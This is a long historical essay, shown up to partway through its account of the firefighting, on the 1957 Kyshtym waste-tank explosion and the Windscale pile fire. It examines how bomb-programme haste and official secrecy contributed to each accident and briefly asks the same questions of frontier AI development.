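# The Kyshtym and Windscale accidents of 1957: bomb-program haste, official secrecy and what they suggest about AI development

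## Two plutonium programs and two accidents in 1957

The Kyshtym and Windscale accidents released radioactive material, eleven days apart in the autumn of 1957, from plants that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. On 29 September a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plant in the southern Urals. On 10 October operators at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, found one of their two reactors on fire. Both plants were less than ten years old, and both governments had wanted their plutonium quickly. After the accidents, the governments kept important facts from the public for about thirty years. According to Davies (2017), *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*, Britain released the report of its official inquiry in 1988 and the Soviet Union acknowledged the explosion in 1989.

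### From uranium to plutonium, and to waste

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country that wants it has to make it from uranium. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, whose atoms split when a neutron strikes them. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Each split, or fission, gives off heat and more neutrons. Some of those neutrons split more uranium-235 atoms, which keeps a chain reaction going, and uranium-238 atoms absorb others. *Reactor Operations*, a short US Department of Energy history of the wartime reactors, describes how uranium-238 becomes plutonium. An atom that absorbs a neutron becomes uranium-239, with 92 protons and 147 neutrons. One of its neutrons then turns into a proton, making it neptunium-239. A second neutron does the same, leaving plutonium-239, with 94 protons and 145 neutrons.

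Plutonium's advantage is that ordinary chemistry can extract it, because it is a different element from the uranium around it. Uranium-235 also works in a bomb, but it is the same element as uranium-238, and separating the two takes an enormous plant that exploits their slight difference in weight. British planners after the war estimated that a uranium bomb would need ten times as much fissile material as a plutonium bomb and give half the explosive force. They also expected a reactor to cost about half as much as a uranium enrichment plant.

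Extraction is still laborious because the used fuel contains so little plutonium. At Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington state, producing one pound of plutonium took roughly 4,000 pounds of uranium, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford*. Workers pushed the used fuel out of the reactor into a basin of water and left it there for two or three months to become cooler and less radioactive. They then dissolved it and extracted the plutonium in more than a dozen chemical steps. The leftover liquid went into underground tanks.

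That liquid is high-level waste. When a uranium atom splits, it forms lighter atoms, most of them unstable, and these fission products stay in the liquid when the plutonium is removed. They account for nearly all the radioactivity that weapons production leaves. *Linking Legacies* (1997), the US Department of Energy's inventory of what the American weapons program left behind, shows that high-level waste makes up about one percent of the volume of the department's radioactive and hazardous waste and some 95 percent of its radioactivity.

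High-level waste also heats itself, because its decaying atoms emit particles and rays whose energy becomes heat when the surrounding liquid absorbs them. Operators can stop a chain reaction by inserting control rods that absorb neutrons, but they can't stop decay. They can only remove the heat and wait, normally for several centuries, according to ICRPaedia's *High level waste* (2019), a glossary entry on radiation protection. A tank of fresh high-level waste therefore needs working cooling as long as it is full. If the cooling fails, the liquid warms, its water evaporates, and the salts left at the bottom keep getting hotter.

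### The pile and the energy in its graphite

Neutrons leave a splitting atom too fast to split the next one efficiently, but graphite slows them down well. The first reactor, built at the University of Chicago in 1942, was a pile of graphite bricks with uranium set among them, and the larger reactors that followed were also called piles. Each of the two piles at Windscale held about 2,000 tons of graphite, pierced from front to back by 3,440 horizontal fuel channels. Each channel held a row of 21 fuel cartridges, which were uranium rods about a foot long sealed in aluminum cans. The can kept air away from the uranium, which can catch fire when hot, and had fins on the outside to help shed heat. To unload a channel, workers pushed fresh cartridges in at the front until the irradiated ones dropped out at the back into water. They could also load cartridges of other materials, such as lithium,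 from which neutrons make tritium, a form of hydrogen for use in hydrogen bombs. Hanford cooled its reactors with river water, but Windscale used air, which passed once through the channels and up a chimney about 400 feet high with filters at the top, so anything that escaped from a damaged cartridge and got past the filters spread over the countryside.

The graphite in a pile slowly stores energy because fast neutrons knock carbon atoms out of their places in the crystal, as the physicist Eugene Wigner worked out during the war. A single neutron of typical high energy can displace around 900 atoms. Many drop straight into a vacant place, but some lodge out of position, and each of these holds a little energy, known as Wigner energy. When the graphite is warmed to about 250 °C, the atoms begin to fall back and release this energy as heat, which warms the graphite next to them and frees more.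 Researchers have measured as much as 2,700 joules in a gram, enough in principle to raise its temperature by thousands of degrees, though the usual amount is far lower. Reactors that run hot avoid the problem because the atoms move back before much energy can collect. The Windscale piles ran cooler, so their operators had to release the energy deliberately, in an operation called an anneal or a Wigner release. They shut the pile down, cut off the main flow of air, and then ran the reactor at low power until the graphite was warm enough for the release to start and spread.

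### Why both countries were in a hurry

In the summer of 1945 the United States tested one atomic bomb and dropped two on Japan. The test device and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium from Hanford. The Soviet leadership gave ending the American monopoly priority over almost everything else and put Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, in charge of the effort. More than 40,000 labor-camp inmates and prisoners of war built Mayak and the closed town beside it, which went by a postal code, Chelyabinsk-40, and did not appear on public maps. The first reactor started in June 1948, and its plutonium went into the first Soviet bomb, whose test in 1949 ended the monopoly. Mayak then started three more, larger graphite reactors between April 1950 and September 1952, and every load of fuel from them added liquid to the waste tanks.

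Britain was also in a hurry, but the country it had to catch up with was its ally. The British had merged their bomb project with the American one under an agreement of August 1943, and they expected to keep exchanging knowledge in peacetime. Congress ended the exchange with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which created a class of "restricted data" that American officials could not pass to any foreign country, including wartime partners. This mattered a great deal for plutonium production, because British scientists had worked on the bombs at Los Alamos, but only one of them, James Chadwick, had been allowed to visit the wartime project's reactors.

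A cabinet committee had begun to examine a British bomb program in August 1945, before the Act that Hampshire (2025), in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, treats as the start of Britain's own nuclear development. The Act removed the alternative of relying on American help. British ministers feared having to face an aggressor alone, and worried about the country's rank. William Penney, who took charge of designing the bomb and ten years later chaired the inquiry into the Windscale fire, argued that having made an atomic bomb was now the test of a first-class power. The military chiefs estimated that Britain would need 200 bombs by 1957. Construction at Windscale began in September 1947, and the two piles started up in October 1950 and June 1951. Britain exploded its first device off Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

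In March 1955 Winston Churchill, then prime minister, publicly committed Britain to building a hydrogen bomb. This program faced a second deadline, because the United States and the Soviet Union were moving toward talks on a test ban that might take effect in 1958. A country that had not tested its hydrogen bomb by then might never get the chance. There was no time to build a new reactor to make the tritium, so the existing piles had to produce it.

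Both programs thus worked under race pressure, meaning pressure to accept more risk so as not to fall behind a rival or miss a deadline that a rival sets. The Soviet Union was trying to match an enemy, while Britain was trying to keep its standing with an ally and to finish before two larger powers ended its chance to do so. American secrecy also added to Britain's haste, because British engineers were not told how to build a production reactor and had to work much of it out themselves under time pressure.

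### Units and the event scale

A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The documents of the 1950s used a much larger unit, the curie, which is 37 billion becquerels. The Mayak tank held about 20 million curies, or about 740 petabecquerels (a petabecquerel is a million billion becquerels).

Neither unit measures harm. A figure in curies, the US Department of Energy notes, doesn't account for the type of particle or the energy that each decay releases. It also falls over time, at a different rate for each isotope. Judging an accident requires its source term, which lists the substances released and the amount of each. About two thirds of the radioactivity that spread beyond Mayak came from cerium-144 and its decay product, which had largely gone within two years. Strontium-90 and its decay product made up only about a twentieth, but strontium-90 takes 28.8 years to lose half its activity,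 and the body deposits it in bone as it does calcium. A separate unit, the sievert, measures the effect on a person by weighting the dose according to the biological damage that each kind of radiation does. Most people receive a few thousandths of a sievert a year from natural sources.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates the overall severity of an accident from 1 to 7. The European Nuclear Society describes each step as roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor accident of 1986, is rated 7. According to the *INES User's Manual* (2009) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), experts convened by the agency and a sister body drew up the scale in 1990. The levels now given to the two 1957 accidents are therefore judgments made more than thirty years later.

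### The explosion and the fire

At about 4:20 p.m. on 29 September 1957, a steel and concrete tank holding 70 to 80 tonnes of high-level waste exploded at Mayak after its cooling failed. The explosion was chemical, not nuclear, and sent a plume about 1,000 meters into the air. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007) puts the release at 740 petabecquerels, about 90 percent of which fell within five kilometers of the tank. The wind carried the remaining 74 petabecquerels north-north-east and deposited them over a strip about 300 kilometers long and 30 to 50 kilometers wide, known as the East Urals Radioactive Trace (EURT). Over the next 22 months, the authorities moved about 10,700 people out of the most contaminated areas. The accident was named after Kyshtym, the nearest town shown on maps, because the town that housed Mayak's workers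 did not appear on them. It is rated level 6 on the event scale.

The Windscale fire broke out during an anneal, a heating of the graphite in Pile No. 1 that operators began on 7 October 1957. On 10 October they looked into the channels and found cartridges burning, and they brought the fire under control the next day. By then enough radioactive iodine had escaped through the chimney that, as Davies records, the authorities banned milk from an area of 500 square kilometers. Neither pile ran again. Penney's committee delivered its findings to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, on 26 October. The government published its own account, a White Paper, on 8 November but withheld the committee's text, the Penney Report, which became public in January 1988. A scientific journal reprinted it in full as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017). The IAEA lists the fire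 at level 5.

### Haste and secrecy as causes and costs

To show that haste caused either accident, one has to find a decision that somebody made to save time and that a slower program would probably have made differently, then trace a physical path from that decision to the fire or the explosion. The failure of two hurried plants within a fortnight is not enough evidence, because a hurried plant can fail for other reasons. The record of other plants also matters, both those built under the same pressure that did not fail in this way and those built without that pressure that did.

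Secrecy can do different kinds of harm before and after an accident. Beforehand, it can keep a warning or a measurement from the engineers who need it. Afterwards, it can leave people on contaminated land without the facts about their own exposure and keep operators of similar plants from learning what went wrong. Secrecy may have had little to do with how an accident began and still have made its consequences worse, so a single overall judgment of it would not be very useful.

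The same two questions apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. The first is whether competition leads developers to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, and the second is whether outsiders learn of problems in time.

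## What program records show about haste

Most of the decisions that could connect haste with the two accidents date from 1945 to 1956, and historians know much more about the British ones. The UK Atomic Energy Authority commissioned Margaret Gowing to write an official history of the program up to 1952. Her assistant, Lorna Arnold, later wrote *Windscale 1957*, the standard book on the fire. Arnold had unrestricted access for some thirty years to papers that the public could not see, according to *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998). Much of what outsiders know about Mayak comes from technical papers that Soviet officials released, and visits that they allowed, from 1989 onward.

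The effects of haste are hard to separate from other causes in these records, because both programs were also short of knowledge and of money, land or staff. If the people in charge didn't know something important, extra time would have helped only if they had spent it on research or somebody had told them. A government that could not pay for a safer plant, or had nowhere to put one, would have had the same problem on a slower schedule.

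### Air cooling and the choice of site

British engineers first assumed that their plutonium reactors would use water, as Hanford's did. A reactor of that size needed about 140 million liters a day, and the water had to be exceptionally pure or it would corrode the tubes around the fuel. Water also absorbs some neutrons, so a reactor that lost its water would lose its cooling and speed up its chain reaction at the same time, and the fuel could melt. The Americans worried about this too. Leslie Groves, the general who had run their wartime project, told the British in 1946 that he would not be surprised to hear by telephone any morning that one of the reactors had gone up.

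To deal with this risk, American rules required a reactor to be at least 50 miles from any town of more than 50,000 people, 25 miles from any of more than 10,000 and 5 miles from any of more than 1,000. Groves also added a 30-mile, four-lane highway for evacuating the area. In Britain, only the north and west of Scotland met the distance rules. *The story of the Windscale Piles* (Hampshire, 2022) gives this lack of land as the reason for the change to air cooling. Ministers could have put the reactors in Canada, as Chadwick and the physicist John Cockcroft suggested, but Britain would have had to borrow the money there, and the Canadian government would have owned and controlled the plant. The leading Scottish site, at Arisaig on the west coast, would have been hard to staff because it was so remote, and the purification plant it needed could have caused a two-year delay.

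Designers working for Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of building the plutonium factories, now reconsidered air cooling and proposed putting fins on the cartridges. Tests at Harwell, the government's atomic research establishment near Oxford, showed that with fins, air at ordinary pressure could cool a plutonium reactor, though not a large power station. Hinton estimated that giving up water would cut the cost by 40 percent, and the simpler design would also take less time to build. Work on water cooling stopped in April 1947. Planners then relaxed the distance rules and chose a disused ordnance factory on the Cumberland coast, which already had a railway siding and a nearby lake to supply water.

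Haste was one reason for choosing air cooling at Windscale, along with cost, the shortage of land and the safety advice of the day. The engineers believed the alternative was more dangerous, but the pile they chose blew oxygen over hot uranium.

In 1946 the engineer R. G. Newell suggested enclosing the core in a pressure vessel, which would have made it safer and yielded more heat from a core of the same size. Hinton later asked to build the second reactor with pressurized gas, but the cabinet committee refused and ordered two air-cooled piles. A design that was ready to build had obvious appeal for ministers who wanted bombs soon, although cost may have mattered as much.

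### Graphite, early warnings and clipped fins

Because of American secrecy, the British knew little about how graphite behaves under neutron bombardment. In 1948, while Windscale was under construction, Walter Zinn, the director of Argonne National Laboratory, visited Britain and explained that irradiated graphite swells across the direction of extrusion but not along it. Machinists were already cutting the blocks when Hinton's engineers redid their calculations and found that their design would not work. The engineers rescued the design by standing the blocks on end and leaving gaps for them to swell into. Hinton still expected the piles to last about five years, and ten at most, while the scientists predicted fifteen to thirty-five.

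William Marley, a Harwell physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, warned that a release of Wigner energy could make a fire in a control rod worse. Edward Teller, the physicist later known for his part in the American hydrogen bomb, visited Harwell in 1948 and warned that a release might set a fuel rod alight, which is close to what happened nine years later. British scientists set these warnings aside because they considered the danger slight beside that of a water-cooled reactor, and there is no sign that a minister or a deadline forced the decision. Haste had a less direct effect. Construction had started before anyone in Britain understood the graphite, so a warning in 1948 could change the design only at great expense.

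The bluntest British statement about haste concerns the chemical plant that would extract the plutonium. Gowing (1974), in *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a selection from the official history, quotes a 1949 letter in which Hinton wrote that the urgency of the work "demands that we take risks which are quite abnormal". He had promised plutonium by the end of March 1952, but the chemists had worked out the process with only about 20 milligrams of it, and the Canadian pilot plant meant to confirm their results was running a year late. Lord Portal, his superior, answered that even a million pounds spent on wide margins would be well spent, which convinced Hinton that Portal did not understand the problem. The abnormal risk was mainly that the plant would fail to work, since nobody expected to be able to enter it for repairs. It did work, and Windscale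 made its first plutonium metal on 31 March 1952. The letter is good evidence of the pressure on Hinton but provides little evidence about the piles.

Time ran short at the piles in the summer of 1950. Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, had told Hinton that Pile No. 1 would need more uranium than planned to sustain a chain reaction. Aluminum absorbs neutrons, so the engineers decided to trim a sixteenth of an inch from the fins of every cartridge. According to Lowry (2017), they had no time to send the cartridges back to the factory at Springfields, in Lancashire. A team under Tom Tuohy clipped about a million fins on site in August and September. Pile No. 1 started up in October, but even with the trimmed fins it ran about 30 percent below its design rating.

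The engineers clipped the fins because of an error about the core. A slower program that had made the same error would also have had to remove aluminum, losing the same cooling surface, so the deadline explains only where the work took place. Russell, in *Britain's Chernobyl?*, an essay on Keele University's website, instead treats the clipping as a sacrifice of safety to save time.

### Unexplained heat in 1952

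On 7 May 1952 the temperature in Pile No. 2 rose although the pile was shut down. Operators started the blowers and it cooled. In September the same thing happened in Pile No. 1, this time with smoke. The operators knew that the blowers would cool the graphite but would also feed any fire. They decided to start them, and the pile cooled. The smoke came from lubricating oil that the air had carried from the blower bearings into the hot core. The investigators concluded that the heat came from Wigner energy, which the graphite had begun to release on its own.

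The decision to keep the piles running shows the influence of the schedule more clearly than any other British decision. The operators were worried, but closing the piles would have left the weapons program without plutonium and set it back by as much as four years. They chose regular anneals instead, and carried out the first in January 1953. The 1957 fire broke out during a later anneal, so this decision led fairly directly to the accident.

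Even a program without a deadline probably would not have closed the piles. Planners had estimated the cost of the pair at between £30 million and £35 million, and any owner would have hesitated to scrap them within two years of starting them up. A slower program could more easily have taken a smaller step, such as pausing for a year to measure how much energy different parts of the core held before annealing became a normal part of running the piles. But even a pause would have delayed the plutonium that the bomb program was waiting for.

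### Tritium for the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb program that Churchill announced in March 1955 meant that the Windscale piles urgently had to produce tritium as well as plutonium. The historian Serhii Plokhy holds that operators there were responding to government pressure for more of both, according to Szalai's review of his book, *'Atoms and Ashes,' a Frightening Tour of Six Nuclear Accidents*. The tritium cartridges are the best place to look for the effects of that pressure, because their design changed twice in under two years.

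Each tritium cartridge at Windscale held a rod of lithium and magnesium, both of which burn readily. The first rods were half an inch thick and sat in an ordinary can for irradiating materials. The next were 0.65 inches thick, in an aluminum can surrounded by a lead sleeve for weight and a second aluminum can. In December 1956 the designers changed to a rod one inch thick in a single aluminum can, without the lead. The thicker rod had about 2.4 times the cross-section of the one before, so each cartridge could make much more tritium, but only one layer of aluminum now separated the alloy from the air. Penney's inquiry could not rule out that one of these cartridges started the fire.

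According to the records, engineers removed the lead because they feared it would melt. The fear was sensible, since lead melts at 327 °C and an anneal could heat parts of the graphite above that. But it doesn't explain why they also removed the outer can or made the rod so much thicker. Those changes fit a demand for more tritium from the same number of channels. An engineer with more time might have kept the outer can and replaced the lead with a metal that melts at a higher temperature. This is an inference from the dimensions and dates, and it is less secure than the link between the schedule and the decision of 1952.

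The failure of the first British hydrogen bomb test in May 1957 cannot have caused the cartridge redesign of December 1956. The London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* dates the second test to 31 May 1957, and the first had taken place only about two weeks earlier. A familiar version of the story, which makes the case for haste look stronger, puts the failed test first. The government then demands five times as much tritium, the designers enlarge the cartridges in response, and managers dismiss warnings from the technical staff. The warnings may well have been real, since anyone who worked with the alloy would have known that it burned. But the story is usually told without naming who gave the warning or who rejected it, which makes it weaker evidence than the warnings of Marley and Teller.

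The deadline for testing the hydrogen bomb also kept the piles in service. By October 1957, Pile No. 1 had run for seven years, two more than Hinton had expected.

### Cockcroft's filters

The decision about the chimney filters went the other way. In 1947 Terence Price, newly recruited to Harwell, calculated what would happen if fuel caught fire and the cooling air carried the radioactive dust up the chimney. He raised the danger with Leonard Owen, who chaired the committee designing the piles. "Don't be so silly lad," Owen replied, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and said that nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Price then went to John Dunworth, who was responsible for Harwell's reactors, and Dunworth took it to Cockcroft.

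On a visit to Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, Cockcroft learned that workers had found particles of uranium oxide around an air-cooled reactor, and he came back determined to have filters. Filters belong at the foot of a chimney, but the first 70 feet of the chimney for Pile No. 1 were already up, so the filters had to go at the top. Builders had to hoist 200 tons of structural steel, along with brick, concrete and equipment, about 400 feet up. Hinton's office called the filters Cockcroft's follies.

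The argument over the filters started again once the piles were running. Pushing air through them cost about £3,000 a week in extra blower power, and Hinton proposed removing them because the piles had operated for some time without trouble. Gethin Davey, the general manager at Windscale, objected, and the site's works committee sided with him. In 1955 surveyors found particles of uranium oxide in the surrounding countryside. They came from thirteen cartridges that had overshot the water channel on leaving the pile and slowly oxidized in the air duct. Some of the filters were faulty, and the staff repaired them. Windscale also kept improving the filter material. Glass wool tore when washed, and the oiled glass fiber that replaced it lasted ten days. In the summer of 1957 workers began installing a much better fiber bonded with resin. During the fire, the filters held back much of the radioactive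 dust.

A hurried program could still spend heavily on a precaution against an accident that had never happened. Cockcroft's independence mattered, because Price's warning had failed with the man responsible for building the piles on time. It succeeded with Cockcroft, who had equal standing and, as head of Harwell, did not answer to Hinton or Owen. Haste made the precaution more expensive, because the builders had begun the chimney before anyone had decided whether it needed a filter. Luck also played a part, since Cockcroft ordered the filters partly on mistaken evidence. Investigators later established that the particles at Oak Ridge had come from a nearby chemical plant, not from the reactor.

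### The river, the lake and the tanks at Mayak

The Soviet schedule was shorter than the British one. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) dates the start of construction of the closed town to November 1945, the government decree on the plant to April 1946, and the arrival of the first forty specialists to that October. The first reactor started twenty months after they arrived. Windscale's first pile took just over three years from the start of construction. The size of the workforce at Mayak is uncertain. Cochran and colleagues give a reported figure of 70,000 camp inmates, while other accounts give 40,000 prisoners.

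From 1949 Mayak discharged its liquid waste, including diluted high-level waste, into the Techa, a small river beside the plant. About 28,000 people lived in 38 villages along the next 237 kilometers, and the river was the main source of drinking water for many of them. A survey in the summer of 1951 found extreme contamination at Metlino, a village of 1,200 people seven kilometers downstream. At the worst spots on the river bank, one hour's exposure gave a dose of about 0.05 sieverts, more than most people receive from natural sources in ten years. Researchers later estimated the average dose to Metlino's inhabitants at 1.4 sieverts. Among roughly 28,100 exposed people along the river, a study found 37 cases of leukemia, compared with the 14 to 23 expected.

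The plant's managers responded to the survey in September 1951 by diverting the waste to Lake Karachay, a shallow 45-hectare lake with no surface outlet. That year they also built the first of several dams to hold back the waste already in the river. But they did not warn the people downstream, so secrecy did harm well before 1957, and without any accident. About 124,000 people along the Techa and the rivers below it received elevated doses. The authorities began moving villagers away in 1953 and had relocated about 7,500 by 1960.

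Mayak's cheap solution of dumping waste in the lake became permanent. The plant kept sending medium-level waste there after 1953, and by 1990 the lake held about 120 million curies of long-lived radioactivity, six times the total activity of the tank that exploded. In 1967, after a dry winter and a hot summer, wind carried dust from the exposed lake bed across 63 villages, some of which had already been contaminated by the 1957 fallout.

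There is strong evidence that haste led to the dumping of waste in the river. The Soviet program built the reactors and the separation plant before it had a place to keep their most dangerous waste. Hanford's underground tanks show that storing such waste was technically possible in the 1940s. Ignorance may explain why nobody foresaw how much radioactivity would settle in the first few kilometers of the riverbed, but it doesn't explain why the plant started up without adequate storage. Soviet leaders could have found the steel and labor for tanks if they had been willing to wait.

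The tank store, which opened in 1953, was a buried concrete trench lined with stainless steel. Its walls were 1.5 meters thick, and it had room for 20 steel tanks of 300 cubic meters each, cooled by water flowing around them. The plant kept the liquid waste there for about a year, until it was cooler and less radioactive, and then treated it again to recover more plutonium and uranium. Some of the monitoring instruments failed, and the radiation in the trench was too strong for anyone to go in and repair them. As liquid evaporated, the tanks grew lighter and floated upward, which broke the seals on the pipes and contaminated the cooling water. The plant then had to clean that water in the same section that processed the waste. It lacked the capacity to do so, so the operators began cooling the tanks only at intervals instead of continuously. The store was still running this way in 1957, when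 one of the unmonitored tanks lost its cooling.

Mayak cooled the tanks intermittently, and the immediate reason was a shortage of equipment. The pace of the program probably made the shortage worse, because slower plutonium production would have generated less waste and left more capacity for cleaning the water. The design was also at fault because nobody could reach the instruments. Designers can make that mistake on any schedule, although a trial run with less radioactive liquid might have exposed it. Cochran and colleagues name no engineer who warned about the tanks or official who overruled one. The argument that haste caused the explosion therefore rests on the order in which Mayak built things and the condition of the store, and it lacks the kind of evidence about motives that exists for Windscale.

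### Warnings, hindsight and the slower program

Lists of ignored warnings can mislead because people remember the ones that came true. Groves expected a disaster at a water-cooled pile. If one of Hanford's had exploded, his 1946 remark would now be famous, and the British engineers who turned to air cooling would look farsighted. To judge whether it was careless to set Teller's warning aside, one would need to know how many other warnings the same scientists heard in those years and how many came to nothing, and nobody has counted them. Some warnings are also missing from the records. The minutes of the meeting at which Price first raised the need for filters reportedly left out his objection, so later readers depend largely on participants' memories.

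Arnold distrusted such memories and told Barnaby that she checked everything against the documents. She said she had been pressed to leave something out only once, when a well-known man, whom she would not name, wanted her to drop her conclusion that the government had been unfair to the Windscale workers. She kept it, and her refusal makes her account of the pressures on them more reliable.

Her larger verdict, that the fire was an accident waiting to happen, is harder to support from documents. Nuclear Engineering International also quotes her as saying that the accident "had become inevitable". Files can show that Hinton felt rushed, that Teller gave a warning, and that closing the piles in 1952 would have delayed the bomb, but not what would have happened if Britain had taken five more years. Britain would still have been short of land and cut off from American research, and its engineers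 might still have preferred air cooling to water cooling. Even the actual design and schedule didn't make a fire certain, since Pile No. 2 had the same cooling, the same clipped fins and its own series of anneals, and it never burned.

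## The Penney inquiry and the cause of the Windscale fire

Arnold's verdict covers ten years of decisions, but the committee of inquiry under William Penney only had to explain why Pile No. 1 caught fire during one particular anneal, and it had to do so quickly. The UK Atomic Energy Authority appointed it on 15 October 1957, three days after the firefighters turned off their hoses. The committee met at Windscale from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people, some of them more than once, and examined 73 technical exhibits. It finished its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* on 26 October.

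Five men signed the report. Penney was the director of the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston. Basil Schonland was deputy director of Harwell, J. M. Kay was professor of nuclear engineering at Imperial College, and Jack Diamond was professor of mechanical engineering at Manchester. David Peirson, the Authority's secretary, was also the committee's secretary. An MP had asked for an independent inquiry, but the committee was not independent of the Authority. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, told the Commons that Kay and Diamond belonged to the Authority's panel of engineering consultants (Hansard, 1957). Diamond had also worked at Harwell in the 1940s, on the tests that showed air could cool a plutonium pile. Windscale itself existed to supply Penney's establishment. The committee could follow technical evidence without much explanation, but these ties left it badly placed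 to ask whether the weapons program had demanded too much of the piles.

The committee heard its witnesses within a fortnight of the fire, while memories were fresh, and could compare their accounts with the temperature charts. The 234-page transcript, which stayed secret even longer than the report, contains rival physical explanations of the overheating. In *The Windscale Incident*, a University of Cambridge exercise, physics undergraduates take Penney's place, read the evidence and decide between these explanations. The committee could not examine the burned part of the core because it was too radioactive, and nobody inspected it closely for another fifty years.

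### Anneals from 1953 to 1957

The operators carried out the first anneal on Pile No. 2 in January 1953. They put thermocouples into the core to measure its temperature, switched off the blowers at 11:15 p.m. and raised the power to 4 megawatts, about 2 percent of the design level. At 3 a.m. the readings from two thermocouples jumped. The release had begun, and they shut the reactor down. Fourteen hours later they judged the release to be over, turned on the small shutdown fans and then the main blowers, and got the pile ready to restart.

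Between August 1953 and July 1957, Windscale staff annealed Pile No. 1 eight times and Pile No. 2 seven times. Harwell scientists attended the first two or three anneals and then left the work to the operators. The work never became routine, because each anneal went differently. Over the years, the energy stored in the graphite also became harder to release and required higher temperatures. The highest graphite temperature recorded in each anneal varied between 310 and 420 °C.

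J. L. Phillips, the assistant manager, asked Hinton's engineering office at Risley for enough thermocouples to give a complete picture of the core. Risley could supply 66 for the graphite and 20 for the uranium. *Resolving the Technical Uncertainties in the Decommissioning of an Accident Damaged Reactor* (Cross, Mullineaux and colleagues, 2005) puts the core's contents at about 50,000 graphite blocks and 70,000 fuel cartridges. That is about one thermocouple for every 750 blocks and one for every 3,500 cartridges.

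Meanwhile the interval between anneals doubled, from 20,000 megawatt-days to 30,000 and then 40,000. A megawatt-day is the energy that a reactor produces by running at one megawatt for a day. The operators used this unit because the total energy produced is a fair guide to how many neutrons have struck the graphite. At the design power of 180 megawatts, the intervals come to 111, 167 and 222 days of running. Some retellings give the same figures in megawatt-hours, which can't be right because the pile would then have needed an anneal every nine days or less. A longer interval meant fewer shutdowns and more plutonium, so pressure for output is a likely motive for the change, though there may have been technical reasons too.

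The ninth anneal of Pile No. 1 followed a longer interval than any before it. Some parts of the graphite had also not released their energy during the eighth anneal. If the eighth came after an interval of 30,000 megawatt-days, these parts had been storing energy for about 70,000 megawatt-days by the ninth.

*Decommissioning preparations for the accident-damaged Pile 1 reactor at Windscale, UK* (Cross, 2013) gives an accumulated exposure of 41,000 megawatt-days for Pile No. 1 and 15,000 for Pile No. 2. These figures are far too low to be lifetime totals and must run from each pile's last anneal. At full power, 15,000 megawatt-days takes 83 days, which points to an anneal of Pile No. 2 in mid-July 1957. Pile No. 2 therefore had much less energy to release in October than Pile No. 1, although the two shared a design.

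### The ninth anneal

The operators shut down Pile No. 1 at 1:13 a.m. on Monday 7 October and switched off the main blowers. They checked the graphite thermocouples, replaced the faulty ones and turned off the shutdown fans. At 5 p.m. they began slowly withdrawing the control rods, and at 7:25 p.m. the chain reaction restarted. By 1 a.m. on Tuesday the power meter read 1.8 megawatts and two thermocouples had reached 250 °C, hot enough for a release to begin. The operators put the rods back in, and by 4 a.m. the reactor was off.

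At nine that morning most of the thermocouples showed the graphite cooling. Ian Robertson, the physicist on duty, thought the release was dying out before it had spread through the core, so he decided to heat the pile again.

Operators had applied a second heating before, but on stricter conditions. In 1954 and 1955 they waited 24 hours, until every thermocouple showed a falling temperature. In 1956 they went ahead when all but one showed a fall. Robertson went ahead seven hours after the first heating had ended, when most showed a fall. Each change was fairly small and followed an anneal that had ended well, so the operators had little reason from experience to stop relaxing the conditions.

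The second heating began at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 8 October. *Characterisation Progress at the Windscale Pile Reactors* (Ervin, 2008), a paper by an engineer on the later dismantling project, gives its end as 7:25 that evening. On Wednesday most of the graphite was around 350 °C, but position 20/53 climbed to 405 °C. The numbers give the row and column on the front face of the pile, and each position covers four fuel channels. The operators opened the dampers, the flaps that control airflow to the chimney, for a few minutes to let cooling air through. After they repeated this three times, temperatures were falling everywhere except at 20/53.

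In the committee's sequence, the odd behavior of 20/53 appeared only after Robertson had heated the pile again. It was therefore probably a symptom of damage already under way, and he could not have taken it as a warning. Some retellings move it earlier, to Tuesday morning, and make it his reason for reheating the pile.

On Thursday 10 October the operators opened the dampers for fifteen minutes at about noon and for five minutes at 1:40 p.m. Both times, detectors in the chimney registered more radioactivity. The natural explanation was a burst cartridge, a familiar problem that the staff had recorded ten times in 1952 alone. At 1:45 p.m. the operators switched on the shutdown fans to cool the core so that they could look for a burst cartridge.

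The staff had a scanner at the back of the pile for locating burst cartridges. Its 32 nozzles sampled the air from 32 channels at a time, and a full sweep took about 57 minutes. But the scanner had jammed in the heat, as it had in earlier anneals. The staff thus knew they would lose their means of locating a burst cartridge during the operation most likely to damage one, and they had carried on annealing without a replacement.

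At 4:30 p.m. the thermocouple at 21/53, next to the troublesome position, read 450 °C. Men opened the plug at the front of the pile, looked in and saw glowing metal.

### Putting the fire out

Colleagues telephoned Gethin Davey, the general manager, at 3:45 p.m. and reached his deputy, Tom Tuohy, at 5. Davey had influenza, and Tuohy was at home looking after his family, who all had it too. About 120 channels, or as many as 150 according to Ervin, were burning or red-hot. Men in protective suits tried to push the cartridges out of the back of the pile with steel rods, but the rods came out red-hot and many of the cartridges would not move. The crew then used scaffolding poles, and emptied the channels around the fire to stop it spreading. They had to pause to change the skips that caught the falling cartridges, because too many cartridges close together under water could have started a new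 chain reaction.

Tuohy climbed about 80 feet to the top of the pile to look down at its rear face. At first he saw a dull red glow, then yellow flames by 8 p.m. and blue ones by 8:30, which suggested that the graphite itself was burning. Ervin gives a highest indicated temperature of 1,300 °C, while popular accounts give 3,100 °C, about twice the melting point of the steel the men were pushing into the channels.

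At 4:30 on Friday morning the operators fed carbon dioxide from the neighboring Calder Hall reactors into one channel, with no noticeable effect. The supply was small, but more might not have helped, because hot magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide almost as readily as from air.

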